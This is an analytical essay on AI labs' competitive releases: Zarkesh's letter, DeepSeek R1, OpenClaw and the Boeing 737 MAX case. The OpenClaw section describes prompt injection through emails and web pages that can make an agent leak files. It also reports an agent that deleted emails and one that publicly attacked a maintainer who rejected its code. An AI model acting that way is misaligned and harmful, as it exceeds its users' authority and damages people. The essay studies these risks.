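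The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarks that learning about safety from products already in use fits well with OpenAI's commercial strategy. That is a reason to check the argument more carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. A former Anthropic employee has since made a similar complaint about Anthropic.

### The aim of staying ahead

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a team that built tools for its researchers, and quit around the end of August 2026. One reason, according to the open letter *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), was that Zarkesh was no longer confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. The letter was published in late November and updated on December 1.

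Zarkesh accepts that the company's founders and staff sincerely want to do good, but thinks the problem starts with those good intentions. People who believe that Anthropic is more responsible than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. According to the letter, Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should work on making models more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to see progress toward AI that improves itself as desirable. Zarkesh also notes that Anthropic dropped a promise to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

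The letter's most original point is that Anthropic's case for pushing ahead gives its employees a motive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. If the main justification is that nobody else can be trusted to lead, every sign that OpenAI has become more careful weakens it. Zarkesh says this bias was hard to notice from the inside, among intelligent and well-meaning people who shared it.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, this distrust would count as enmity whether the reasons for it are selfish or altruistic. A lab that believes its rival winning would be a disaster for humanity could cut more corners on safety than one that only wants money.

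Zarkesh makes two larger claims with less support: that Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race, both directly and by giving Chinese developers a better model to imitate, and that its hawkish attitude toward competitors and China has held back cooperation. Zarkesh doesn't estimate how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic. Because Zarkesh joined two years after the first Claude, the letter isn't firsthand evidence about the decision to hold that model back, but it is firsthand evidence of how people inside the company reasoned in 2025 and 2026. Zarkesh was disturbed by how much justification seemed to be needed for any decision that risked letting Anthropic fall behind.

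Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with making real sacrifices by bringing in outside evaluators, moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and delaying training of its next frontier model. Delaying training goes further than the 2022 delay or the restriction of Mythos Preview, because a company can still use an unreleased model internally but can't use one it hasn't trained.

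Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to a Business Insider report cited in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal adds that Zarkesh wants Amodei and Altman to talk directly. Zarkesh considers OpenAI's recent publication of closely guarded figures on how well its models predict text "a true olive branch", but allows that OpenAI may favor a slowdown based on those figures because it would benefit. Every workable rule will suit some labs better than others, so Anthropic will always be able to find a reasonable objection, and Zarkesh doubts that even Anthropic could tell whether the objection was really about safety.

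## Two launches from outside the leading labs: DeepSeek in 2025 and OpenClaw in 2026

Google and Anthropic could hold their chatbots back because nobody outside the two companies could use the underlying models. By 2025, much more was available to outsiders. That January, DeepSeek, an AI lab in Hangzhou, China, gave away a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming. A year later, Peter Steinberger, an independent developer, drew a huge following with OpenClaw, a program that uses commercially available models from other companies to operate a user's computer. DeepSeek mostly showed rivals what a competitor could do and at what cost, while OpenClaw mostly showed them what people wanted.

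### What R1 offered that o1 did not

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced one such model, o1, on September 12, 2024. OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to make its chain of thought more productive. Free ChatGPT users could not use o1, and paying users saw only summaries of its reasoning.

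In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation for hiding the rest of o1's reasoning. OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning, and did not want to show users text that it had not trained the model to keep acceptable. It also cited "competitive advantage", which Willison took to mean stopping rivals from training their own models on the reasoning. eWeek's *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* reports that OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to trick o1 into revealing its reasoning.

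DeepSeek (2025) released a reasoning model, R1, on January 20 and said it performed on par with OpenAI's o1. Anyone could try R1 and read its reasoning on DeepSeek's chat site, and anyone could download its parameters, or weights, under a license that allows commercial use. DeepSeek also expressly let others train models on R1's output, which OpenAI seems to have been trying to prevent with its own models.

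VentureBeat reported that developers paid $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1, compared with $0.55 and $2.19 for R1. R1 was about 27 times cheaper. A company can sell at a loss, so the price alone didn't prove that R1 cost little to run, but other firms could download the model and measure the cost.

DeepSeek also published much of its method. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes an earlier version that reasoned well but whose output was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek fixed these problems and made the model more usable with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and several more rounds of training, one of them aimed at making the model helpful and harmless.

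Attentive competitors had some warning. *Reasoning Revealed* describes an earlier preview of R1 that was free for up to 50 messages a day, showed its reasoning, and roughly matched o1-preview, the first public version of o1, on several tests. DeepSeek had already said it would release R1 openly, but had not given a date.

### The app and Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek released its phone app on January 10, before R1, and the app ran on V3, the lab's general-purpose model. On January 27 it overtook ChatGPT as the top free iPhone app in the United States, according to Daily Sabah's *Making waves in US, China's DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on App Store*. Most of the rise happened within a few days. Economy Middle East reported that the app ranked 133rd on Google Play on January 24 and 14th by the following week. China accounted for 23% of its downloads and the United States for 15%.

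Also on January 27, shares of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in US stock market history, according to heise online's *DeepSeek hype*. Investors presumably feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips. R1's price and the paper describing the model had already been public for a week, but the app's ranking was new that weekend. The app's popularity therefore seems to have drawn investors' attention to cost information that specialists already had.

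### Which responses were already planned

OpenAI released a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, on January 31, eleven days after R1, but it had planned the timing before R1 came out. In December, Quartz reported that the company planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January. On January 17, Altman said it would come in "a couple of weeks", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT o3-mini will be free for all* (2025). *Reasoning in High Gear* reports that OpenAI later said it had kept to its original schedule, and the news reports from before R1 support this. No comparable plan is public for Google's Bard.

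DeepSeek may have influenced the price of o3-mini. Altman announced on January 23 that free users would get the model, in a post quoted by Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s ‘o3-mini’ is free for all users*. This was three days after R1's release and four days before DeepSeek's app reached first place. There was not yet much sign of a mass audience, so if Altman was reacting to DeepSeek, he was reacting to a capable free model. He could also have made the decision earlier.

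OpenAI (2025) said o3-mini was the first reasoning model it had offered to free users. It also tripled the daily message limit for two of its paid plans, from 50 with the previous small model to 150. Days earlier, Microsoft had made o1 free in its Copilot assistant, according to *OpenAI launches new o3-mini reasoning model with a free ChatGPT version*.

On February 6, OpenAI began showing users more of o3-mini's reasoning. TechCrunch (2025) attributed the change to pressure from DeepSeek and other rivals, while OpenAI said it wanted to help people understand how the model thinks. The new display was still a summary, and TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1* noted that some users complained about that. Hiding the reasoning protected OpenAI less from competitors once they could learn from R1's, but it still helped if OpenAI's reasoning was better, which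 may be why the company showed only a longer summary.

Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, in December, but not in its consumer app (Kumar, 2025, *After OpenAI and DeepSeek, Google also announces its Thinking model with Gemini*). *Gemini Thinks Faster* describes an improved version labeled 1-21, for January 21. Google could hardly have trained that version in response to R1, which had come out only a day earlier. In early February, Google's *Access the latest 2.0 experimental models in the Gemini app* announced that app users could try the model for free and see its thought process. Google also released a preview of Flash-Lite, its "most cost-efficient model yet", according to ETCentric's *Google Adds Gemini Flash Thinking to Search, Maps and More*. It later gave free users Deep Research, which it had launched for subscribers in December, according to 9to5Google.

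If DeepSeek hurried OpenAI and Google, it therefore mostly hurried their decisions about who could use their finished models, what to charge, and how much of the models' reasoning to show. OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, the full o3, even came later than planned. Altman had said in December that it would follow shortly after o3-mini, but OpenAI released it on April 16 (Fortune, 2025).

Altman also changed his tone on publishing models, saying OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). By April the company was planning an open model. One analyst, Rao, told Fortune (2025) that the plan was not mainly a reaction to DeepSeek. Without an open model, OpenAI could not serve customers who wanted to run one in their own data centers or on a device such as a phone.

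### Baidu reverses course

The Chinese search company Baidu changed more than OpenAI or Google did. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued that keeping models closed was the only viable path. On February 13, Baidu said its chatbot, Ernie Bot, would become free on April 1. It had charged up to 59.9 yuan (about $8) a month for premium features, according to CNN (2025). On February 14, Baidu said it would make its next model open source from June 30, which Reuters called "a major shift in strategy" (*China's Baidu to make latest Ernie AI model open-source*).

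Caixin Global's *DeepSeek's Meteoric Rise Forces Baidu to Drop Chatbot Paywalls* (2025) says Baidu dropped its chatbot fees because of DeepSeek. That is probably right about the timing, but Baidu was already far behind Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, and might have dropped its fees anyway. In January, Doubao had 78.6 million monthly users in China, DeepSeek had 33.7 million and Baidu's Ernie Bot had 13 million, according to Reuters' *Baidu to make latest Ernie AI model open-source as competition heats up*.

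Hours before Baidu said Ernie Bot would be free, Altman promised free ChatGPT users unlimited access to a basic level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. CNN described Baidu's moves as a sign of intensifying competition in China. Announcing a future price commits a company to less than releasing a model does, and it doesn't require anyone to finish testing sooner.

### Safety testing after R1

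OpenAI said it had assessed o3-mini's risks using the same approach as for o1. In December, it had also invited outside safety researchers to apply to test the model, for the first time. The release date did not change, so there is no sign that R1 shortened o3-mini's testing.

The number of people who could use the model did change. According to *Reasoning in High Gear*, o3-mini was the first model OpenAI rated a medium risk for autonomous misuse. OpenAI made it available to everyone on the free plan. Giving a tested model to many more people can increase the total harm from its remaining faults, which a comparison of testing schedules would not show.

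DeepSeek's publication of R1 raised a different problem. A company can correct a model that people use through its website, as Microsoft did with Bing, but it can't recall copies people have downloaded.

### One developer and other companies' models

Steinberger had spent 13 years building a company whose software displays PDFs, and left it with a reported €100 million. He built the first version of OpenClaw in an hour, according to *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026). He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he was annoyed it didn't exist, "so I just prompted it into existence."

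OpenClaw is an agent, a program in which a language model takes actions instead of only writing replies. The user installs it on a computer and sends it a request through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. OpenClaw passes the request to a model, carries out the action the model chooses, and continues until the task is done. It can sort email, manage a calendar, browse the web and run scripts, according to O'Reilly. It runs all the time, so it can act without a new request, and it keeps its memory in plain text files on the user's machine.

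OpenClaw relies on other developers' AI models. Users can connect it to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini or a model running on their own hardware, according to Neurohive. Steinberger supplied only the software around the models, without permission from the companies that made them. By OpenClaw's own account, Anthropic's lawyers objected only to the original name, Clawd. After a short period as Moltbot, the project took its current name at the end of January 2026.

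It isn't clear how long this capability had been latent. O'Reilly compares the excitement with that around AutoGPT, an autonomous agent from April 2023, and asks why OpenClaw took off when so many similar projects had not. Much better models are surely part of the answer. Steinberger noticed only in April 2025 that AI could handle the repetitive parts of programming. When he built his personal agent, the models may have been good enough for only a few months, a much shorter gap than the one before ChatGPT.

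### How many people wanted it

Steinberger published the project in November 2025, but it drew little attention for about two months. It took off after a post on the technology forum Hacker News in late January, according to *Agents Unleashed*. Within days it had attracted two million visitors, and hobbyists had bought out supplies of the Mac Mini, a small computer that could run the agent around the clock.

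The most often quoted figure for OpenClaw is its number of stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It had more than 100,000 at the end of January, 196,000 by February 15 (Willison, 2026), and 247,000 by March 2. A star is a bookmark that takes one click to add, and it doesn't show that anyone installed the program.

Downloads are better evidence, but they overstate the number of users. Weekly downloads peaked at more than 1.5 million in mid-March, according to ifeng's *The Father of the Lobster Is Trapped in the Lobster* (2026), a Chinese article named after the project's mascot. Steinberger and the other contributors were releasing a new version about every two days, so someone who installed each one would have downloaded the program about three times a week. The peak could therefore represent fewer than half a million people. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) puts active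 installations in the hundreds of thousands.

This is tiny compared with the 30 million people reported to be using ChatGPT two months after its launch. But trying ChatGPT took only a free account and a few minutes. OpenClaw's early users had to set it up from a command line, usually pay a model company for every request, and in some cases buy a computer. Going to that trouble and expense shows much stronger demand than signing up for a free website, even if far fewer people do it.

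Interest in OpenClaw then faded. By late August it was gaining about 800 stars a week, down from more than 3,000 a day in the second half of February, and ifeng reports that downloads had fallen back to their level before the craze. A competing program, Hermes Agent, was gaining nearly 9,000 a week, so many users had apparently lost interest in OpenClaw but not in agents.

### The security record

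OpenClaw was dangerous mainly because of the abilities that made it useful. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* applies Willison's term "lethal trifecta" to agents that can read private data, take in content from strangers and send messages out. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or a web page, and if the agent treats them as the user's instructions, it may send the attacker the user's files. Nobody has a reliable defense against this attack, which is called prompt injection. Steinberger told users it was an "industry-wide unsolved problem" in a post quoted by Tsai (2026) in *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)*.

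OpenClaw also had more ordinary security faults. Scans of the internet found more than 900 installations that anyone could connect to without a password, exposing keys to paid services and records of conversations. Panto, a company blog, puts the number of installations reachable from the internet at about 40,000, but some of those may have required a password. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a flaw in versions from before January 29 that made OpenClaw connect to a network address contained in a web link without asking the user. The craze was already under way by then, so many early adopters must have installed a vulnerable version.

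Users could also extend the agent with "skills", small add-ons from a site called ClawHub. *VeriGrey* (2026) points out that anyone with a GitHub account could upload a skill, and that an agent could add skills to itself. In early February the project announced a partnership with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to improve the security of skills. *VeriGrey* notes that such scanners check individual skills but not how the agent behaves when it uses them.

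Some of the trouble did not involve an attacker. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a February news story in which Meta's director of AI alignment described running to the computer during an "email-deletion nightmare" with OpenClaw. That month, a volunteer maintainer of a popular charting library rejected code from an account that seemed to belong to an OpenClaw agent. Willison reported that the agent published a blog post accusing the volunteer of prejudice.

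The most systematic evidence comes from *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), which examined 180 concrete security issues reported on GitHub and 162 relevant discussions on Reddit. It concluded that the same failure recurred at different stages of the agent's work, when OpenClaw trusted something it should have treated as potentially hostile. Reported issues don't measure how many users were harmed, and a popular open project attracts more scrutiny than an obscure or private one. Still, months of fixes had not removed the underlying weakness.

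### OpenAI hires Steinberger

OpenAI's most visible response was to hire OpenClaw's developer, Peter Steinberger. Steinberger wrote in a post that he had spent a week in San Francisco talking with the major labs and seeing unreleased research. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also approached him. On February 15, about three weeks after the craze began, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. OpenClaw would move to an independent foundation, which Altman said OpenAI would support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*).

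Altman expected Steinberger's work to become a core part of OpenAI's products quickly, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents*. Gizmodo described the hire as an attempt to catch up now that agents had become more exciting than chatbots. But OpenAI had its own agent, Operator, and Anthropic had Claude Cowork, so OpenClaw did not necessarily hasten the agents released after it. By hiring Steinberger, OpenAI gained his experience of what users wanted and kept it from Meta, preempting a competitor without releasing anything.

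Others moved faster. AI.com, whose founder had paid $70 million for the web address, ran a Super Bowl commercial in February advertising an easy and secure version of OpenClaw. Willison found that visitors to the site could only reserve a name, and thought it looked like vaporware, a product that exists only as an announcement. In China, the city governments of Shenzhen and Wuxi offered up to 2 million yuan (about $290,000) for each project based on OpenClaw, according to Panto. Chinese models also gained a new way to reach users on January 30, when OpenClaw added support for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo, Wilson reported in *Clawdbot Rebrands Again*.

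On August 31, OpenClaw's developers released version 2.0, which is much easier to install and lets users enter a secret key in a masked field so that it never appears in the conversation. They had gone nearly seven weeks without a stable release and had postponed the launch to make sure the upgrade wouldn't break existing users' settings. By then the craze had passed. They had released 106 stable versions in the previous 230 days, so their earlier speed wasn't simply habit, though it's hard to say whether they slowed down because demand had fallen or because the old code had become unmanageable.

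### Substitutes and complements

The kind of news only partly explains why the responses differed. The two products also had opposite effects on the labs' sales. R1 was a substitute for o1, since a developer who switched to R1 stopped paying OpenAI. OpenClaw was a complement, a product that makes another more valuable, because most of its users had to buy access to a model. Agents can use a great many tokens. In October 2026, Steinberger said he had spent $10 million on tokens in a month, at OpenAI's expense (Cawley, 2026, *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*).

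This fits what happened to prices. After R1, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Baidu all made something free. OpenClaw gave the labs no reason to charge less. It was free, and Steinberger was losing up to $10,000 a month on it before he joined OpenAI. The labs had more to gain from owning the next personal agent and making sure it used their models.

How quickly the labs responded depended on what they had ready. OpenAI and Google answered R1 within weeks because they already had reasoning models and only needed to change a price or what users saw. A personal agent for ordinary people was further off. Steinberger wrote that building one his mother could use would take "a lot more thought on how to do it safely". If OpenAI accepted that judgment, OpenClaw may have led it to expect both more demand and a longer period of testing than it had before.

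OpenClaw's failures also gave competitors a selling point. AI.com advertised "hardening security" along with ease of use. Competition can improve safety when buyers know about a danger and can tell which product avoids it. But most people can't inspect an agent's defenses, and a company can advertise security before it has a product.

### When someone else can do the packaging

Anthropic delayed releasing Claude in 2022, but it couldn't delay other companies' releases, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT anyway. OpenClaw shows that the next surprise launch doesn't have to come from a company with its own model. Thousands of programmers can buy access to good models and build a prototype in an afternoon, and a lab can't know in advance which prototype will become popular.

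Independent developers also have less reason to wait. In the earlier worked example, a lab tests for less time if outsiders bear part of the harm from accidents. Someone giving away software bears little of that harm. Jeff Dean argued that Google faced more reputational risk than a startup, and by the same argument a hobbyist with a weekend project faces even less. Steinberger also had almost no staff to do the testing. He told Fridman that he had been acting as his own legal and security team, and that he came close to deleting the project.

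OpenAI used to review applications built on GPT-3, and such a review might have stopped an agent with access to a user's email and files. A lab could still impose one, but OpenClaw works with models from several competing companies. One lab's refusal would mostly have sent users to a competitor, or to a model such as R1 that they could download and run without anyone's approval.

This can tempt a lab to release a risky product on the grounds that somebody else will do it anyway, and do it worse. The argument is stronger when the lab's version would be much safer and would replace the outsider's, and weaker if the outsider's version would stay small. In early 2026, OpenClaw was too hard for most people to install, which limited the damage. OpenAI can put an agent in front of hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, and Steinberger gave that reach as a reason for joining the company, calling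 the move "the fastest way to bring this to everyone." Even after an outsider reveals the demand, a large lab still decides whether and when to serve it at that scale.

Labs also control models they have not yet sold to anyone. In April 2026, a hobbyist could not have built a product on Claude Mythos Preview without access through Anthropic or one of its partners. That control lasts only until another developer sells or publishes something comparable. With reasoning models, DeepSeek did this 130 days after the release of o1-preview, when it made R1 available for anyone to download.

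## An aviation case: the Airbus A320neo and the Boeing 737 MAX

Much of the evidence on AI companies comes from anonymous sources and executives' recollections. The Boeing 737 MAX case is better documented because two crashes, which killed 346 people, led to official investigations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and others. It covers the aircraft's history from the decision to build it in 2011 to the crashes in 2018 and 2019. The committee's Democratic majority produced the report (Shepardson, 2020, *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*).

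### New engines on an old airframe

Airbus announced the A320neo (short for "new engine option") on December 1, 2010. Hepher (2010) reported in *Airbus in $1.3 billion revamp to boost A320 sales* that the plane would look almost identical to Airbus's existing medium-haul jets but have larger, more efficient engines. Airbus (2010) promised fuel savings of up to 15% and deliveries from spring 2016.

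Re-engining an existing aircraft is closer to packaging than to invention. The engine makers had developed the main improvement, and Boeing could buy it too. CFM International's LEAP engine family powers both the A320neo and the 737 MAX. In 2014, American Airlines became the first customer to order both versions of the engine, according to GE Aerospace's *American Airlines selects CFM's advanced LEAP-1A engine to power 100 A320neo aircraft* (2014). Boeing "had design standing by" for a re-engined 737, according to a Leeham News headline that the House committee cites. An industry analyst estimated in 2011 that re-engining the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for an all-new aircraft.

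When Airbus launched the A320neo, it saw a market for 4,000 aircraft over 15 years, according to CAPA's *Airbus formally offers A320neo* (2010). But by Airbus's count, customers had already ordered more than 6,200 by the time it announced the certification of one version, the A319neo.

### How an order changed Boeing's plan

Boeing underestimated the demand far more. On January 14, 2011, James Albaugh, who ran its commercial aircraft business, told employees that he didn't think Boeing would re-engine the 737. He said every customer he talked to had "a real hard time understanding why a re-engined airplane makes sense." He thought the right answer was probably an all-new small aircraft toward the end of the decade.

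That spring, the chief executive of American Airlines phoned Boeing's chief executive to say that American was about to buy hundreds of jets from Airbus, according to a New York Times report that the committee cites. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade. On July 20 it announced an order for 460 jets. *American orders 460 jets, including re-engined Boeing 737* (Dunlop, 2011) puts the order's value at $38 billion. Airbus got 260 of the jets, including 130 A320neos, and Boeing got 200. Half of Boeing's share was for a re-engined 737 that Boeing had not yet named or launched, according to Australian Aviation.

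Boeing shelved its all-new aircraft to win part of the order, according to DW's *American deal* (2011). On August 30, Boeing formally launched the re-engined 737, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft.

This is better evidence of a changed plan than anything available for Google's Bard, because Albaugh had described the old plan and the reasons for it before the order. It is less certain why Boeing changed its mind. Boeing learned from American's call that a large airline wanted re-engined aircraft, but also that it could lose a major customer. That threat might have been enough to change the plan, even without a new estimate of the whole market. American also had an interest in making the two manufacturers compete for its business.

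Boeing was trying to catch up with Airbus, not to go first. It had less freedom to wait than the follower in the preemption model because airlines order aircraft years before delivery, so Boeing could lose sales to the A320neo before either company had a new plane to deliver.

### How Boeing designed MCAS

The original 737 dates from 1967 and sits low to the ground. On the 737 NG, the generation before the MAX, the engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines farther forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to rise when the aircraft was flying at a high angle of attack, roughly the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too high, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. In a maneuver the FAA requires for certification, test pilots also felt the control column slacken when its resistance should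 have changed smoothly.

Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings. When those proved inadequate, it turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the tail's horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down.

Boeing's engineers originally limited MCAS to high speeds and unusual conditions, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near low-speed stalls, Boeing let the software work at lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

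Each MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. These sensors stick out near the nose, where birds and airport equipment can damage them. If the one in use wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down until the pilots disabled it. Boeing had already built a safer version for an Air Force refueling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick.

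Cost and training requirements influenced the MAX's design. Boeing wanted 737 NG pilots to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In December 2011 it agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and 191 options, so Boeing stood to lose up to about $390 million. Competition probably made avoiding simulator training more important, since an airline that had to retrain its pilots anyway would have had less reason to stay with Boeing.

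In 2013, Boeing's managers rejected an engineer's request for a computer-based backup speed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it could have jeopardized the training goal. That May, Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, listed adding MCAS among the changes that might lead to more training.

The evidence that pressure led Boeing to rely on a single sensor is weaker. Boeing's hazard assessment did not rate an MCAS malfunction as dangerous enough to require a second sensor, and the company expected pilots to cope. That could have been an honest engineering mistake, though Boeing's engineers had several chances to correct it. In December 2015, one asked, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA [angle-of-attack] sensor failures". The following June, another asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", though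 he added that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabilizer badly out of position.

### What Boeing told the FAA

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing ever told the FAA, which did not require the company to do so.

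According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees worried that emphasizing the MCAS software as "a new function" could bring "a greater certification and training impact." They decided to keep using the name internally but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorized to act on its behalf agreed to the plan.

On March 30, 2016, hours after senior managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official who granted it didn't know about the redesign, and the committee couldn't determine whether the pilot knew.

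Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It says it repeatedly told regulators and airlines about the software by name and called it new, and that FAA staff saw the expanded version during flight tests. The committee accepts that the FAA knew MCAS existed, but objects to what Boeing emphasized and left out. A review panel of aviation authorities from several countries similarly found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through disconnected groups. Boeing had not updated some certification documents after the redesign. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

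### The crashes and the official findings

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. A sensor had again given false readings, and MCAS had activated four times.

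The FAA grounded the MAX three days later. In December 2018, between the crashes, it had estimated that the fleet could have 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. It had let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

The first of the committee's five themes is "production pressures." The committee describes "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with the A320neo, which led the company to cut costs, hold to its schedule and avoid slowing production. In 2012, for example, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one type of electronics testing for the MAX. Managers later kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule. The committee concludes that this pressure endangered the public in several instances.

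The committee's report also quotes other investigations, whose findings are narrower. Investigators of the Lion Air crash criticized the reliance on one sensor and the decision to leave MCAS out of the manuals. They wrote that the pilots, not knowing about MCAS, might have mistaken it for Speed Trim. They also documented failures outside Boeing. A mechanic had installed the faulty sensor the day before the crash, and on the first flight after the installation, the crew regained control by cutting electrical power to the stabilizer but did not record doing so. The international panel and the Department of Transportation's inspector general focused on how Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA. In the quoted passages, the investigators explain how the MAX failed, while the committee also blames competition for some of the choices behind the failure.

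### How much competition explains

The A320neo's success changed which aircraft Boeing built. It also led indirectly to MCAS, the software Boeing added to compensate for the position of the larger engines. But this doesn't show that hurry caused the crashes, because a company that wasn't rushing could have put new engines on the 737 and made the same mistakes.

More than seven years passed between Boeing's decision and the first crash. Airbus planned a little over five years between launching the A320neo and delivering the first one. Boeing took almost five years and nine months from launching the MAX to its first passenger flight, in May 2017. By that measure Boeing did not rush, although fitting new engines may have been harder on the 737, which sits lower to the ground than the A320. Boeing's engineers also had years to act on the 2012 simulator test, so lack of time is a poor explanation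 for why they didn't.

The 787 Dreamliner, an all-new Boeing aircraft, had similar problems. Aviation authorities grounded it in 2013 after two battery fires. Accident investigators found that Boeing had made flawed safety assumptions, that FAA oversight was inadequate, and that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had missed critical deficiencies. These problems cannot have been a response to the A320neo, because the FAA had certified the 787 before the MAX was far along. Many current and former employees blame a change in Boeing's culture after its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. Boeing also had money for testing despite the competition, since it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019.

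No similar disaster followed the launch of the A320neo, the 737 MAX's rival. One possible explanation is that catching up is more dangerous than leading, since Airbus chose when to launch and Boeing had to respond. Another is that the A320 sits higher off the ground than the 737, which made larger engines easier to fit. We can't tell from one pair of aircraft how much each factor may have mattered.

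Hindsight is also a problem because the committee's staff knew which system had failed and could search for every warning about it. Probably all large engineering projects, including those that end safely, produce emails about cost and schedule. The 2013 minutes are stronger evidence than the countdown clock because they connect a specific commercial worry to a specific choice about what to tell regulators.

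### What applies to AI releases

The most useful lesson for AI is that commercial pressure can weaken safety through many small decisions, without anyone openly trading safety for speed. At Boeing, these included what to call a feature, whether to put it in a manual, and how seriously to take a colleague's question. Teal approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had called a malfunction catastrophic.

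The preemption model assumes that a company knows the expected cost of accidents. Boeing's leaders seem not to have known it, and the training goal gave employees a reason not to draw attention to it. By January 2020, the crashes had cost Boeing itself nearly $19 billion, almost 50 times the most it could have owed Southwest.

Labels can reduce scrutiny at AI companies too, as when Google called Bard an experiment. So can building on a familiar product. The FAA certified the MAX as a modification of the 737, despite 201 significant changes from the previous generation. The international panel found that this process handled individual changes well but did not adequately address how they worked together. A lab that adds web access, memory and a mass audience to a model it has already tested could also fail to examine how those changes work together.

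Some of the differences make AI look riskier. Boeing could not deliver the MAX until the FAA had certified it, whereas AI companies face no approval process as detailed. Certification gave Boeing's engineers requirements to meet and left records that investigators could later check, although it didn't prevent the crashes.

AI companies also work much faster than aircraft makers. Microsoft capped the length of Bing's conversations within days, while the MAX was still grounded 18 months after the second crash. Quick repairs limit the harm from faults that people notice, but a release schedule of weeks or months leaves employees fewer chances to raise the kind of questions Boeing's engineers asked in 2015 and 2016.

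Finally, a plane crash is hard to miss. It happens at a known time and place, and investigators can usually recover flight data. When two new 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, the pattern was obvious. A chatbot that occasionally gave dangerous medical advice could harm as many people without anyone connecting the cases.

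## What racing does to safety testing

If ChatGPT's success started a race, companies should have spent less time testing the models that came after it. In the earlier worked example, two labs that discover a market ten times larger than they expected cut testing of their next model from 19.1 months to 4.4. OpenAI's reported testing time fell even more steeply, from about six months for GPT-4 to a matter of days for some models in 2025. But over the same years, OpenAI automated many of its tests and began releasing smaller updates, and either change could shorten testing even without competition.

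### From six months to days

OpenAI reportedly spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The company set that schedule before ChatGPT came out, so this testing period is the closest thing to a baseline from before the race for public users.

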